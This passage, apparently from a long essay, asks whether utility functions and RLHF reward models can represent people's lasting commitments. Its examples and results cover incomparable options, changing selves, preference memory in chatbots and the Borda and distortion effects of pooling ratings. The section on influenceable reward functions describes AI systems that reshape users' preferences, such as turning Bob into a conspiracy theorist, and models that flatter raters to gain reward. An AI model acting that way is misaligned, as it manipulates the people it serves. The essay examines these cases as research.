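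A form that makes Mira choose before she has committed herself will not record that the options are on a par. Suppose she compares each pair of options ten times, picking at random when she has no preference. She picks the dictionary five times out of ten against the original teaching post, and five times out of ten against the better-paid one. Between the two posts, she picks the better-paid one every time. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, and no three scores fit all these answers. The best-fitting scores imply that she would pick the better-paid post over the dictionary about 68 per cent of the time, and over the original post about 82 per cent of the time. The real figures are 50 and 100, so the fitted model shows a mild preference for the better-paid post over the dictionary when she has none.

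If the form let her answer "neither", she could at least report the gap in her preferences. Engineers would then need a model that could represent it. They could give each option a range of values and count a preference only where two ranges don't overlap. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists such interval-valued utilities among several alternatives to giving each option a single number, and cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

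Once Mira has committed herself, she will pick the dictionary every time, but those choices also fail to show a commitment. Chang contrasts people who commit to an option with people who drift into it because it is safe or because it will please their parents. Someone who drifted into lexicography might turn down the same teaching posts as Mira for years.

### Putting the person into the outcome

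Defenders of utility functions have a good reply to many of these objections. A utility function can cover any outcome that someone can describe, including who did what. If Tomas cares about keeping his own day of rest, an engineer can count "Tomas works on his day of rest" as a bad outcome in his function, and can do the same with "Lena leaves her brother" in Lena's. Moral philosophers use a similar strategy, called "consequentialising", when they take a theory that doesn't seem to be about producing the best results and include whatever the theory treats as important in a ranking of results. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* explains that an absolute rule against lying then becomes roughly the claim that each person should give infinite negative value to her own lies.

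This strategy can work in many cases, but it has limits. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, starts from the idea that people morally ought to maximise the good. He takes this to require exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, where the permissible options in any choice are always the highest-ranked ones available. He then proves that a moral theory fits this pattern if and only if it meets three conditions.

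First, what is permissible must not depend on who is choosing. Suppose either Tomas or a friend of the same faith has to break the day of rest. If each should keep his own day, Tomas should choose the world in which his friend breaks it, and his friend should choose the world in which Tomas does. No single ranking of worlds gives both answers. One could instead rank pairs of a world and a person, such as "this world, for Tomas". But Brown shows that more than one ranking would then always fit, because nothing either man ought to do depends on how Tomas's pairs rank against his friend's. He concludes that on such a view there is no single good for everyone to maximise, only a different one for each person. This isn't a problem for an engineer who is modelling Tomas alone, but it is for anyone who wants to compare Tomas's function with his friend's.

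The other two conditions matter even for one person. The first is that every choice must include at least one permissible option, so a ranking can't express a dilemma in which everything Tomas could do would be wrong. Brown doesn't think this is much of a loss, because he doubts that such dilemmas exist. The last condition is that if one option is permissible and another is not, the second can't become permissible in a different choice that still includes the first.

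A commitment to doing enough can break this last condition. To adapt one of Brown's examples, suppose Mira accepts any weekly schedule that gives the dictionary at least 80 per cent of the hours in the most generous schedule on offer. If the options are 24, 20 and 16 hours, she needs at least 19.2, so she accepts 20 but not 16. If the options are 20, 16 and 12, she needs only 16, so she accepts both 20 and 16. Any ranking that picked out the acceptable schedules would have to place 20 hours above 16 in the first case and equal to it in the second.

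Even when consequentialising succeeds, it reproduces only a theory's verdicts. Brown says he isn't claiming that acts are right because their outcomes are best. Similarly, a utility function could predict every shift Tomas has refused without representing why he refused it. That might be enough for scheduling shifts. But if his employer began asking people to answer messages at weekends, an assistant would need to know whether Tomas objects to paid work, to travelling or to any interruption of prayer. Edelman and colleagues make this complaint about preference rankings in general, which record that someone puts her health first but not that she does so to be there for her children.

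### Is the problem in the formula or in the data?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that the rewards used in machine learning are more restrictive still than utility functions. In the standard form, the value of a whole course of events is a sum of rewards, one for each step:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here, s is the situation at a given step and a is the person's action. Each reward depends only on s and a, so anything from the past that matters has to be included in s. Suppose s records only where Lena's brother lives and how well he is. Moving him to a good care home then gets the same reward whether or not Lena once promised her parents that she would look after him herself. An engineer can fix this by adding the promise to s, but only if they know about it.

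A utility function over whole histories doesn't have this restriction, but it can fit so many patterns that choices no longer reveal much. In the paper's example, someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, but her purchases fit equally well with a function that gives one point to that exact sequence and zero to every other. To learn from her behaviour, engineers have to make assumptions about what people tend to care about.

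The paper also objects that a single score assumes people can always weigh their different values against one another and rank every option. Sometimes they can't, as with Mira's two careers. How they weigh their values can also depend on the context. Tomas may willingly trade money for convenience when he chooses how to get to work, but refuse to do so on his day of rest. The paper therefore suggests modelling a decision in three stages. A person first judges the options by each value separately, then combines those judgements as far as the context allows, and then decides. This would allow for exclusion and for options on a par, but engineers would still have to find out which values a person has and how she combines them.

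Some of the failures therefore come from the formula. A single score for each option can't represent Mira's two possible careers as being on a par, and a fixed ranking can't represent her 80 per cent rule. Expected utility can't give Tomas's day strict priority once there is any risk of losing it. More data of the same sort wouldn't fix any of these failures, although a richer model might.

But a richer model wouldn't show whether the first boy would have taken the small apple from sympathy or commitment, whether a lexicographer had drifted into her career, or whether Tomas ignores money on his day of rest or would work for enough of it. The data don't contain that information. For Tomas, this is probably a more serious problem than the model's limits, since an ordinary utility function could reproduce nearly everything he does if engineers knew what to put in it. Ratings of a chatbot's answers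 are especially poor evidence, because a rater is usually judging advice to somebody else. She could hold a commitment like Tomas's for her whole life and never rate an answer that bore on it.

The most direct remedy is to ask him. Tomas could explain that the day belongs to God, that no amount of pay changes this, and that he would go in to work if lives were at stake. He might be wrong about himself, or be describing the person he would like to be, so an engineer would still want to see what he does when offered a well-paid shift. But one refusal would not show whether he will feel the same in ten years.

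## How can a system tell a lasting commitment from a passing wish?

A rating records what someone thinks at one moment, but a commitment has to hold even when the person would rather drop it. If Tomas is tired one evening and accepts a well-paid shift on his day of rest, he may have given up the commitment, or he may regret the choice by morning. An assistant that works with him for years will see many such choices and will need a way to decide which to act on.

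Asking someone the same question again is of limited help. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to a repeated case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. Some of them gradually relied more on whichever feature mattered most to them, such as the years of life a transplant would add. They may have become clearer about their values, or they may have been tired and used a simpler rule. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, even when they collect them repeatedly, and that engineers would also need to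 know people's reasons.

### Plans and temptation

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) why people don't reopen every question whenever their wishes change. Nobody has time to work out what to do from scratch at each moment, and other people need to know what to expect. We therefore settle some questions in advance and fill in the details later. Someone with a plan sets aside options that conflict with it before she compares the rest. Once Tomas has planned a week around his day of rest, he looks for shifts only on the other six days.

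In a later essay, "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention" (1998), Bratman imagines a pianist who plays at a club every night and has dinner beforehand with a friend who loves good wine. Wine spoils his playing. Before dinner and after the show, the pianist would rather play well than drink, but at dinner he would rather have the wine. A system that followed his latest preference would give him the wine. Bratman thinks the pianist can rationally stick to his plan, because he will be glad afterwards if he does and sorry if he doesn't.

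An assistant could use the same test. If Tomas has regretted it every time he worked on his day of rest, tonight's wish to take the shift is probably a temptation. But the test relies on his later attitude, which is sometimes what he made the commitment to guard against.

### Whose preferences count?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise that she will never consent, whatever he says later. He regards his ideals as essential to who he is, so he wants her to think of the man who has lost them as somebody else.

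In Derek Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist signs a document that will give away the land he expects to inherit. Only his wife can revoke it, and she promises him that she won't, even if he later asks her to. If he changes his mind at fifty, Michael Bratman's test, which depends on whether a person would later regret keeping to a plan, seems to favour the older man, who would be sorry to lose the estate. But his wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it. An AI assistant with the power to revoke the document would be in her position. If it followed his present preferences, any passing wish could undo a commitment. If it followed his past ones, it might hold him to ideals that he now has good reasons to reject. Following his future preferences would also be difficult, because they are hard to predict and the assistant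 might influence them.

It could also try to take all of them into account. Richard Pettigrew defends this approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He speaks of a person as a series of selves, each with its own utility function, and recommends choosing by a weighted sum:

U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

Here, o is an outcome, each u is that outcome's value to one of the selves, and the weights w add up to 1. Pettigrew doesn't think there is a single correct set of weights. For example, someone may give more weight to the selves who have most in common with her present self, and she may owe something to past selves whose sacrifices she benefits from.

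Suppose the nobleman values giving away the land at 10 while he has his ideals and at 0 once he has lost them, and values keeping it at 0 while he has them and at 8 afterward. If each decade of his adult life counts as one self with equal weight, and he keeps his ideals for one decade out of four, keeping the land wins by 6 to 2.5. His young self would need a weight above 4/9 to reverse this. His commitment loses in the same way as Mira's recordings did, except that his own later selves outvote it. That may be the right result, since he will have to live with the decision for the thirty years after he loses his ideals. But unless the weights reflect the difference, the formula gives the same answer whether he reasoned his way out of socialism or just got used to being rich.

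The nobleman can at least guess what his older self will want, but L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes can't. Someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about most. So she can't find the numbers for Pettigrew's sum by imagining her future. Data about thousands of other parents might supply them, but Paul objects that relying on such data would leave her own point of view out of one of the most personal choices of her life. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

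Christine Korsgaard objects to seeing a person as a series of selves. In "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency" (1989), a reply to Parfit, she points out that even a small action takes time, so anyone who acts has to identify with her own future. Long projects depend on this even more. At thirty, Mira could only begin her dictionary, which she expected to take decades. If Korsgaard is right, Mira's commitment belongs to the person who lives through all those years, so it isn't one self's preference to be weighed against those of her other selves.

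This explains why keeping a commitment on a bad day needn't feel like obeying a stranger, but it doesn't settle when someone may give a commitment up. If the nobleman at fifty is the same person who signed the document, he seems to have as much right to revoke it as he had to sign it.

### When the system changes the person

The nobleman's ideals might fade without anyone trying to change them. An AI system that talks to someone every day could change that person's ideals because its training rewarded doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order her fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries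 about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her earlier self.

The step-by-step rewards described earlier came from one fixed function of the situation s and the action a, which here is the system's. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both s and θ:

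(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be good according to one θ and bad according to another. If no single way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach, engineers have to decide which θ counts.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first showing scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If every step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three showings add up to 100, and the system does best by converting him and showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If every step is scored by his initial preferences, it does best by leaving him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system does best under this same rule by keeping him one, and by winning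 him back if he ever loses interest.

The mathematics doesn't show that Bob's conversion is bad. The same numbers could also fit a change most people would welcome, such as a reluctant pupil learning to love music.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue in such cases:

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Each moment's value to the person as she is then | It steers her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
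| The value of everything to the person as she is at the end | It can do anything to her, as long as she approves afterwards |
| The value of everything to the person as she was at the start | It may stop her from changing her mind, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
| Value according to the preferences she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on those preferences, and may still influence her |
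| Each moment's value to her then, without altering how her preferences would have developed | It may be able to do little or nothing |
| The value of the next step only | It is less capable, and may still use tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| Value according to one set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still push her away from those preferences |
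| Results at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences she could have | Often only inaction qualifies |

Each of the eight either permits influence that people might not want or is too cautious to be much use. The third can go wrong even when it respects an ambition. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows this wish encourages him until he becomes one, and he then hates the life. People do knowingly take on projects that will make them unhappy, so the assistant hasn't obviously failed him.

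The examples are very simple, and they show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. But better data about the person wouldn't remove the problem, because the model already assumes that the system knows every set of preferences she could have and how its own actions would change them. The problem may already affect chatbots, because Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles the second objective in the table. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering or persuading them.

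Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and propose limits on how they do it. They divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values. Tomas's wish for extra money and his attachment to the day of rest then belong to different layers, and a system can notice when they conflict. It may pursue what it estimates to be good for him only if the total conflict stays within a limit:

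D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

D is the disagreement between the layers at each step, γ is a number up to 1 that can make later disagreement count for less, and ε is the limit. A second condition is that Tomas must not be too dissatisfied with how things went when he looks back at the end.

A system could meet the first condition by weakening Tomas's faith until it no longer conflicted with the money. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on AI systems that serve people with conflicting motives, describes a similar danger. Someone asks an assistant to make her more productive at work, and it makes her care less about her friends, family and sport. If the system changed Tomas thoroughly enough, he would approve when he looked back, so it would meet the second condition too. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, which might prevent this.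 But they call their framework a sketch, and they leave open the modelling choices that determine how to measure conflict between layers.

Limiting change is also risky. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which studies the problem across whole populations, warns that systems closely tied to users' past preferences will suit them less and less as values change.

### Do assistants remember what people tell them?

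An assistant can't keep to a user's commitment if it doesn't retain it. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions to test whether models follow a preference stated earlier in a conversation. In one example, a user says that he doesn't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where an ordinary answer would probably include jazz. When the researchers inserted ten turns of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question, most of the models they tested followed the preference less than 10 per cent of the time.

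On questions about restaurants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 7 per cent after ten turns, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 50. Adding a sentence that reminded the models to consider the user's preferences raised the scores to 45, 91 and 98 per cent respectively. The models had often recorded the preference but given it no weight. After 300 turns, o1-preview still scored 98 per cent with the reminder, but the other two scored only 2 and 5. All three models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current assistants.

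Zhao and colleagues also tested contradictory preferences. When a user stated one preference and later its opposite, the models followed the later one more often than when it was the only preference in the conversation. That would be right if someone's taste in food had changed, but a mistake with the pianist at dinner.

Later tests cover change more fully. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) gives chatbots the histories of invented users whose preferences shift with events in their lives, then checks whether the chatbots track these changes. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) uses 1,000 invented users with more than 20,000 preferences between them, some of which change over several sessions. *PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference and the request the same but varies the situation, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other. Tomas's exception for a hospital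 emergency has the same structure.

### Holding firm and letting go

These tests leave out the two things that matter most for a commitment. An assistant should be able to keep to the commitment when the person is tempted to drop it, and should let him abandon it if he has really changed his mind.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) comes closest to testing temptation. It uses 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but also wanting a punishing workout. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B defended the goal for ten rounds while another copy, playing the user, argued against it. The defender increasingly sided with the immediate preference. It gave way more often when the simulated user cited invented personal experience,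 but a description of the user's personality and background made no significant difference by itself. The experiment used one model and no real people. The scenarios also fixed in advance which wish was the real goal, so the results can't show whether an assistant would recognise a real change of mind.

*JaleesBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in religious advice. Ansari, an assistant that assumes its users are Muslim, scored highest overall but gave way most when users insisted or made a personal appeal. The researchers added an instruction telling it not to retract sound advice because a user was insistent or hurt, or wanted to leave faith out of the conversation. That might help a believer on a bad evening. But someone leaving the faith might also ask to keep it out of the conversation, and the instruction makes no exception for him.

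Designers of software that limits screen time face the same problem on a smaller scale. A website block may not help a user who can easily override it, but if she can't override it at all, she may get frustrated and remove the software. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes tools between these extremes, including one that makes people type a string of digits before they can open a distracting app. An assistant could similarly ask Tomas to wait until morning before it accepted a shift on his day of rest. If he had changed his mind for good, the delay would do little harm unless the shift was that night.

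Tomas could also tell the assistant in advance how to treat such requests, as the nobleman told his wife, but leave himself a way out. He might ask it to argue with him once and then do as he says, or to stop raising the subject for good once he has asked in three different months.

A better test would pair two users who make the same request to drop the same religious commitment. One has previously asked the assistant to talk him out of dropping it on evenings like this, and has regretted giving in before. The other has had doubts about the commitment for a year and has stopped going to services. The assistant should remind the first user what he said and accept the second user's decision. An assistant that always gave in or always held firm would get only one of the two right.

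## What happens to a minority's commitments when ratings are pooled into one reward?

Most users never tell an assistant how to treat their commitments, so its advice to them depends largely on habits it learned from pooled ratings. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 raters preferred an answer that recommended weekend work, and the gap between two scores could reproduce that split exactly. With more answers to rank, there may be no set of scores that fits every comparison. The best-fitting scores are then a compromise between raters, which under ideal conditions follows an eighteenth-century voting rule.

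### From comparisons to votes

For each comparison, the training program calculates a penalty, known as the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = log(1 + e^−d), where d = r(winner) − r(loser)

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the winner is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 if the winner is 2 points behind. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss.

Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons for one request and can give each answer any score they like. Let q(z) be the probability that answer z comes up as a candidate, and let P(y, z) be the share of comparisons that y wins against z. An answer's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative:

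B(y) = Σ q(z) P(y, z)

The sum is over all answers z, and an answer paired with itself counts as half a win. The best-fitting rewards rank the answers in the order of their Borda scores. In the proof, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) is the Bradley–Terry probability from earlier that an answer d points ahead will win.

1. The loss for one comparison equals −log σ(d), so the average loss is the sum of −q(y) q(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all ordered pairs of answers.
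2. If developers raise r(y) slightly and leave the other scores alone, the average loss changes at the rate q(y) Σ q(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]. The square bracket holds the predicted win rate of y against z minus the actual one.
3. At the lowest possible loss this rate must be zero for every answer, because otherwise a small change in some score would lower the loss further. The average predicted win rate of y therefore equals its average actual win rate: Σ q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = B(y).
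4. Now fix the best scores and let f(t) = Σ q(z) σ(t − r(z)). By step 3, B(y) = f(r(y)) for every answer, with the same f each time. Since f always rises with t, one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for training on human ratings, assuming developers choose pairs of answers uniformly at random. The version above, which allows some answers to come up more often than others, is from Halpern and colleagues. They trace the equation in step 3 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. If one answer wins every comparison, no finite scores fit best, because widening the gap between that answer and the others always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty for large scores.

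A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer to every request, so adjusting one score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simple class of such models, the fitted scores can put one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. A commercial reward model may therefore depart from the Borda order, and not necessarily in a minority's favour.

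### Why widely acceptable answers score well

Suppose someone asks whether to take paid work at weekends, and the candidate answers are "take it", "think it over" and "refuse it". Of 100 raters, 51 rank them in that order. The other 49 rank "think it over" first, "refuse it" second and "take it" last.

| Answer | Wins against "take it" | Wins against "think it over" | Wins against "refuse it" | Average |
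|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Think it over | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| Refuse it | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A majority ranks "take it" first, so it beats each rival head to head, but "think it over" has by far the highest Borda score because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broad acceptability over deep support. Its critics complain that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

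Pooling therefore differs from majority rule, and it can protect a minority from an answer it finds intolerable if there is a compromise that most people like. But developers often reduce the raters' judgements on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that the rewards then follow Copeland's rule instead, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. "Take it" wins two, so it comes first, and the 49 get their last choice.

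"Think it over" leaves Tomas free to keep his day of rest, but it doesn't help him do so. An answer that explained how to tell a manager that he never works that day might help him more. If ten raters ranked that answer first and ninety ranked it last, its Borda score would be only 10 per cent. The ninety may simply find it irrelevant to a question that didn't mention religion, without having anything against religion.

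The reward model scores an answer together with the request, so a commitment stated in the request can affect the score. If Tomas writes that he keeps a day of rest, raters may prefer an answer that respects it even if they don't share his faith. Pooling is more dangerous to commitments that users don't state, and to stated ones that raters disapprove of.

The pooled ranking also depends on which answers are compared. Suppose "keep the day free" beats "take the shift" in 40 per cent of comparisons and "ask for more pay" in 90 per cent, while "take the shift" beats "ask for more pay" in 65 per cent. "Keep the day free" then has the higher average win rate, 65 per cent to 62.5. If developers add a reworded copy of "take the shift", which ties with the original, "keep the day free" falls behind, 56.7 per cent to 58.3, although no rater has changed her mind. Language models readily produce many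 paraphrases of the same advice, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide what counts as close.

### How strength of feeling drops out

Suppose people ask an assistant to plan their working week and say nothing about days off. Plan A uses all seven days, and plan B leaves one free. Ninety of 100 raters see little difference between them, with a utility of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The other ten keep a day of rest, as Tomas does, and have a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B. The mean utilities are

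A: 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.495

B: 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.505

If everyone must get the same plan, B is slightly better on average. But the reward model is fitted to raters' choices rather than their utilities. Researchers usually assume that a rater picks A with probability σ(β[u(A) − u(B)]), where u is her utility and β is her sharpness, or how reliably she picks the option she prefers.

| Sharpness | Each of the 90 picks A | Each of the 10 picks A | A wins overall |
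|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (noisy) | 52.5% | 26.9% | 49.9% |
| 10 (decisive) | 73.1% | under 0.01% | 65.8% |

Noisy raters narrowly favour B, which has the higher mean utility. Decisive raters favour A by almost two to one, although everyone's utilities are the same. The favoured option switches from B to A at a sharpness of about 1.2.

The ten have ten times as much at stake as the ninety. At a sharpness of 1, each of the ten shifts the result away from an even split about nine times as much as each of the ninety, so the data reflect their stronger feelings fairly well. At a sharpness of 10, each shifts it only about twice as much, because the ten's probability of picking B is already close to its maximum of 1, while the ninety now follow their slight preference in most of their choices. The data reflected intensity only because people with weak preferences sometimes chose the other plan.

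Suppose the ten cared less about B and gave it a utility of 0.6 instead of 1. Its mean utility would fall to 0.465, making A the better plan on average. Decisive raters would still choose A 65.8 per cent of the time, to one decimal place, so developers would see practically the same data whether or not B was the better plan. If the raters were perfectly decisive, A would win exactly 90 per cent of comparisons in both cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, likewise find that comparisons from perfectly decisive people show the order of their preferences but not their intensity.

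Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need the money. The case concerns financial need rather than commitment, but it has the same structure. They also prove that if a method always produces the same scores from the same data, it cannot rank options correctly by their average utility in every case, even with unlimited comparisons.

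One could see this as an advantage of pooling. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a rater may feel strongly that a chatbot shouldn't help members of some minority. Williams raised the same problem about prejudice. A system that learned how strongly each person feels would still need a way to distinguish Tomas's attachment to his day of rest from another rater's hatred of his religion, or from a third rater's strong dislike of bullet points.

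### How much can pooling cost?

In the example, choosing A instead of B gives an average utility only about 2 per cent below the best possible. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) examine how large this loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that average utility can be as low as half of the best possible. The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all raters share the same sharpness β.

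If each rater makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This comes to 1.08 for a sharpness (β) of 1 and 5.0 for a β of 10, and is roughly β/2 when β is large. When developers don't limit how far the model can move towards high-reward answers, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this expression, which is 1.17 for a β of 1 and 25 for a β of 10. As β grows, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, or twice the best possible. A rival method that chooses a lottery over answers achieves the best possible distortion.

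The proof of the lower bound uses a small minority with a great deal at stake. Suppose the sharpness is 10 and 4.76 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.01 for each of the others. The special answer's mean utility is 0.0476, five times the 0.0095 of any other. But raters split 50–50 on every pair of answers, because the many weak preferences balance the few strong ones. The data would therefore look the same whichever answer was special, and with a thousand answers a developer could do little better than guess which one it was.

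In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the one they started with, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, most people slightly prefer answer a to answer b, and a tiny minority strongly prefers b. Most comparisons are between a or b and a third answer that the finished model can almost never give. Because of the minority, b does slightly better than a in these comparisons, so RLHF selects the minority's choice even though a has a far higher average utility. Distortion measures the loss to the average person, so a method with low distortion could still leave Tomas with nothing.

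### Indifference or an even split?

When people split evenly between two plans, they may barely care which they get, or half of them may be miserable whichever is chosen. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulated two raters with strong but opposing preferences. Many of their pooled comparisons came out close to 50–50, and a reward model that assumed a single rater matched neither rater's preferences.

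Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what such data can and can't show. When each answer comes from an anonymous rater who has to pick a side, three very different populations can produce the same result:

| Population | A wins | Same rater switches when asked again | Answers "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans neither way but picks a side at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
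| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice identifies the lasting split in the second row, and letting people answer "neither" identifies the missing preferences in the third. Developers need both methods to tell all three populations apart, which matters because the appropriate responses differ. They might average out random error, give the two halves of a split population different answers, or ask people for more information when preferences are missing.

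The amount of lasting disagreement, τ, has a simple formula:

τ = 2 × (D_different − D_same)

D_different is how often two different raters disagree about a pair, and D_same is how often one rater disagrees with herself. In the second row of the table, different raters disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with herself, so τ is 1, its maximum. In the working-week example, decisive raters disagree with one another 45 per cent of the time and with themselves 35 per cent of the time, so τ is about 0.19. Real raters also change their answers, as the people who judged kidney patients did, so a developer who treated all disagreement as lasting could considerably overestimate how much of it lasts.

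Developers may learn more by asking the same person two different questions than by repeating one question, which still can't distinguish a commitment from a strong liking. Suppose 10 per cent of raters prefer the unpopular answer to a question about weekend shifts, and 10 per cent do so on a question about a wedding held on a day of rest. In anonymous data, nobody can tell whether they are the same people. If each rater answers both questions, about 1 per cent will take the unpopular side twice if the two preferences are unrelated, but as many as 10 per cent could if one commitment lies behind both. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that common statistical methods can't use anonymous data to estimate how much raters vary, but can do so if each record contains two preferences from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions,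 two comparisons per person are enough to identify all the types of rater in a population and how common each type is. They add that the time a rater takes to answer may also help show how strong a preference is.

But better information doesn't help if the method doesn't use it. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies with two or more comparisons per rater, as long as the method rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other answer head to head. Most people would consider this restriction sensible, and RLHF satisfies it. Yet in a slightly altered version of the special-answer example, the answer that matters so much to the minority loses every head-to-head comparison. To choose it, developers would have to overrule a majority every time because a few people care much more.

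Siththaranjan and colleagues instead use a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer rather than a single number. They tested it on a dataset where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop showed that the raters' criteria conflicted, even though the model was not told which criterion each rater had used.

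They also scored answers by the bottom 1 per cent of each range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the share of cases in which one model scored the harmful answer higher fell from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, and the model remained just as accurate at judging helpfulness. Applied to the working week, this cautious scoring would favour plan B, because plan A is worthless to a tenth of raters. It would also give any group larger than 1 per cent a near-veto, whatever its reasons. The experiment combined two sets of instructions, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect a conflict between people's commitments.

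### How further training narrows the answers

When developers train the language model on these rewards, the new probability of each answer is, in the ideal case, proportional to

old probability × e^(k × r)

where r is the answer's reward and k is how hard the developers push towards high rewards. With decisive raters, plan A's lead of 65.8 to 34.2 per cent corresponds to a reward gap of 0.65. If the language model originally gave A and B equally often, then with k = 1 it will give A 65.8 per cent of the time, matching the raters. With k = 5 it will give A 96 per cent of the time, and with k = 10 it will give A 99.9 per cent of the time. The reward model still records that many raters preferred B, but users will hardly ever see it.

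Researchers call this narrowing preference collapse. Halpern and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of training made models' answers less varied or amplified majority views. Developers can reduce the collapse by optimizing less strongly for the reward, but they then lose some of the improvements that nearly everyone agrees on.

Varying the plans at random wouldn't help Tomas much. If an assistant gives plan B to a random third of its users, most people who keep a day of rest will still get plan A, and some people who wanted to work all week will get a day off. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, where one type values only the first of two answers and the other values only the second. Any fixed mixture of the answers gives an average utility of 0.5. Giving each type the answer it wants raises the average to 1, but that requires identifying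 each user's type.

### What do data on disagreement show?

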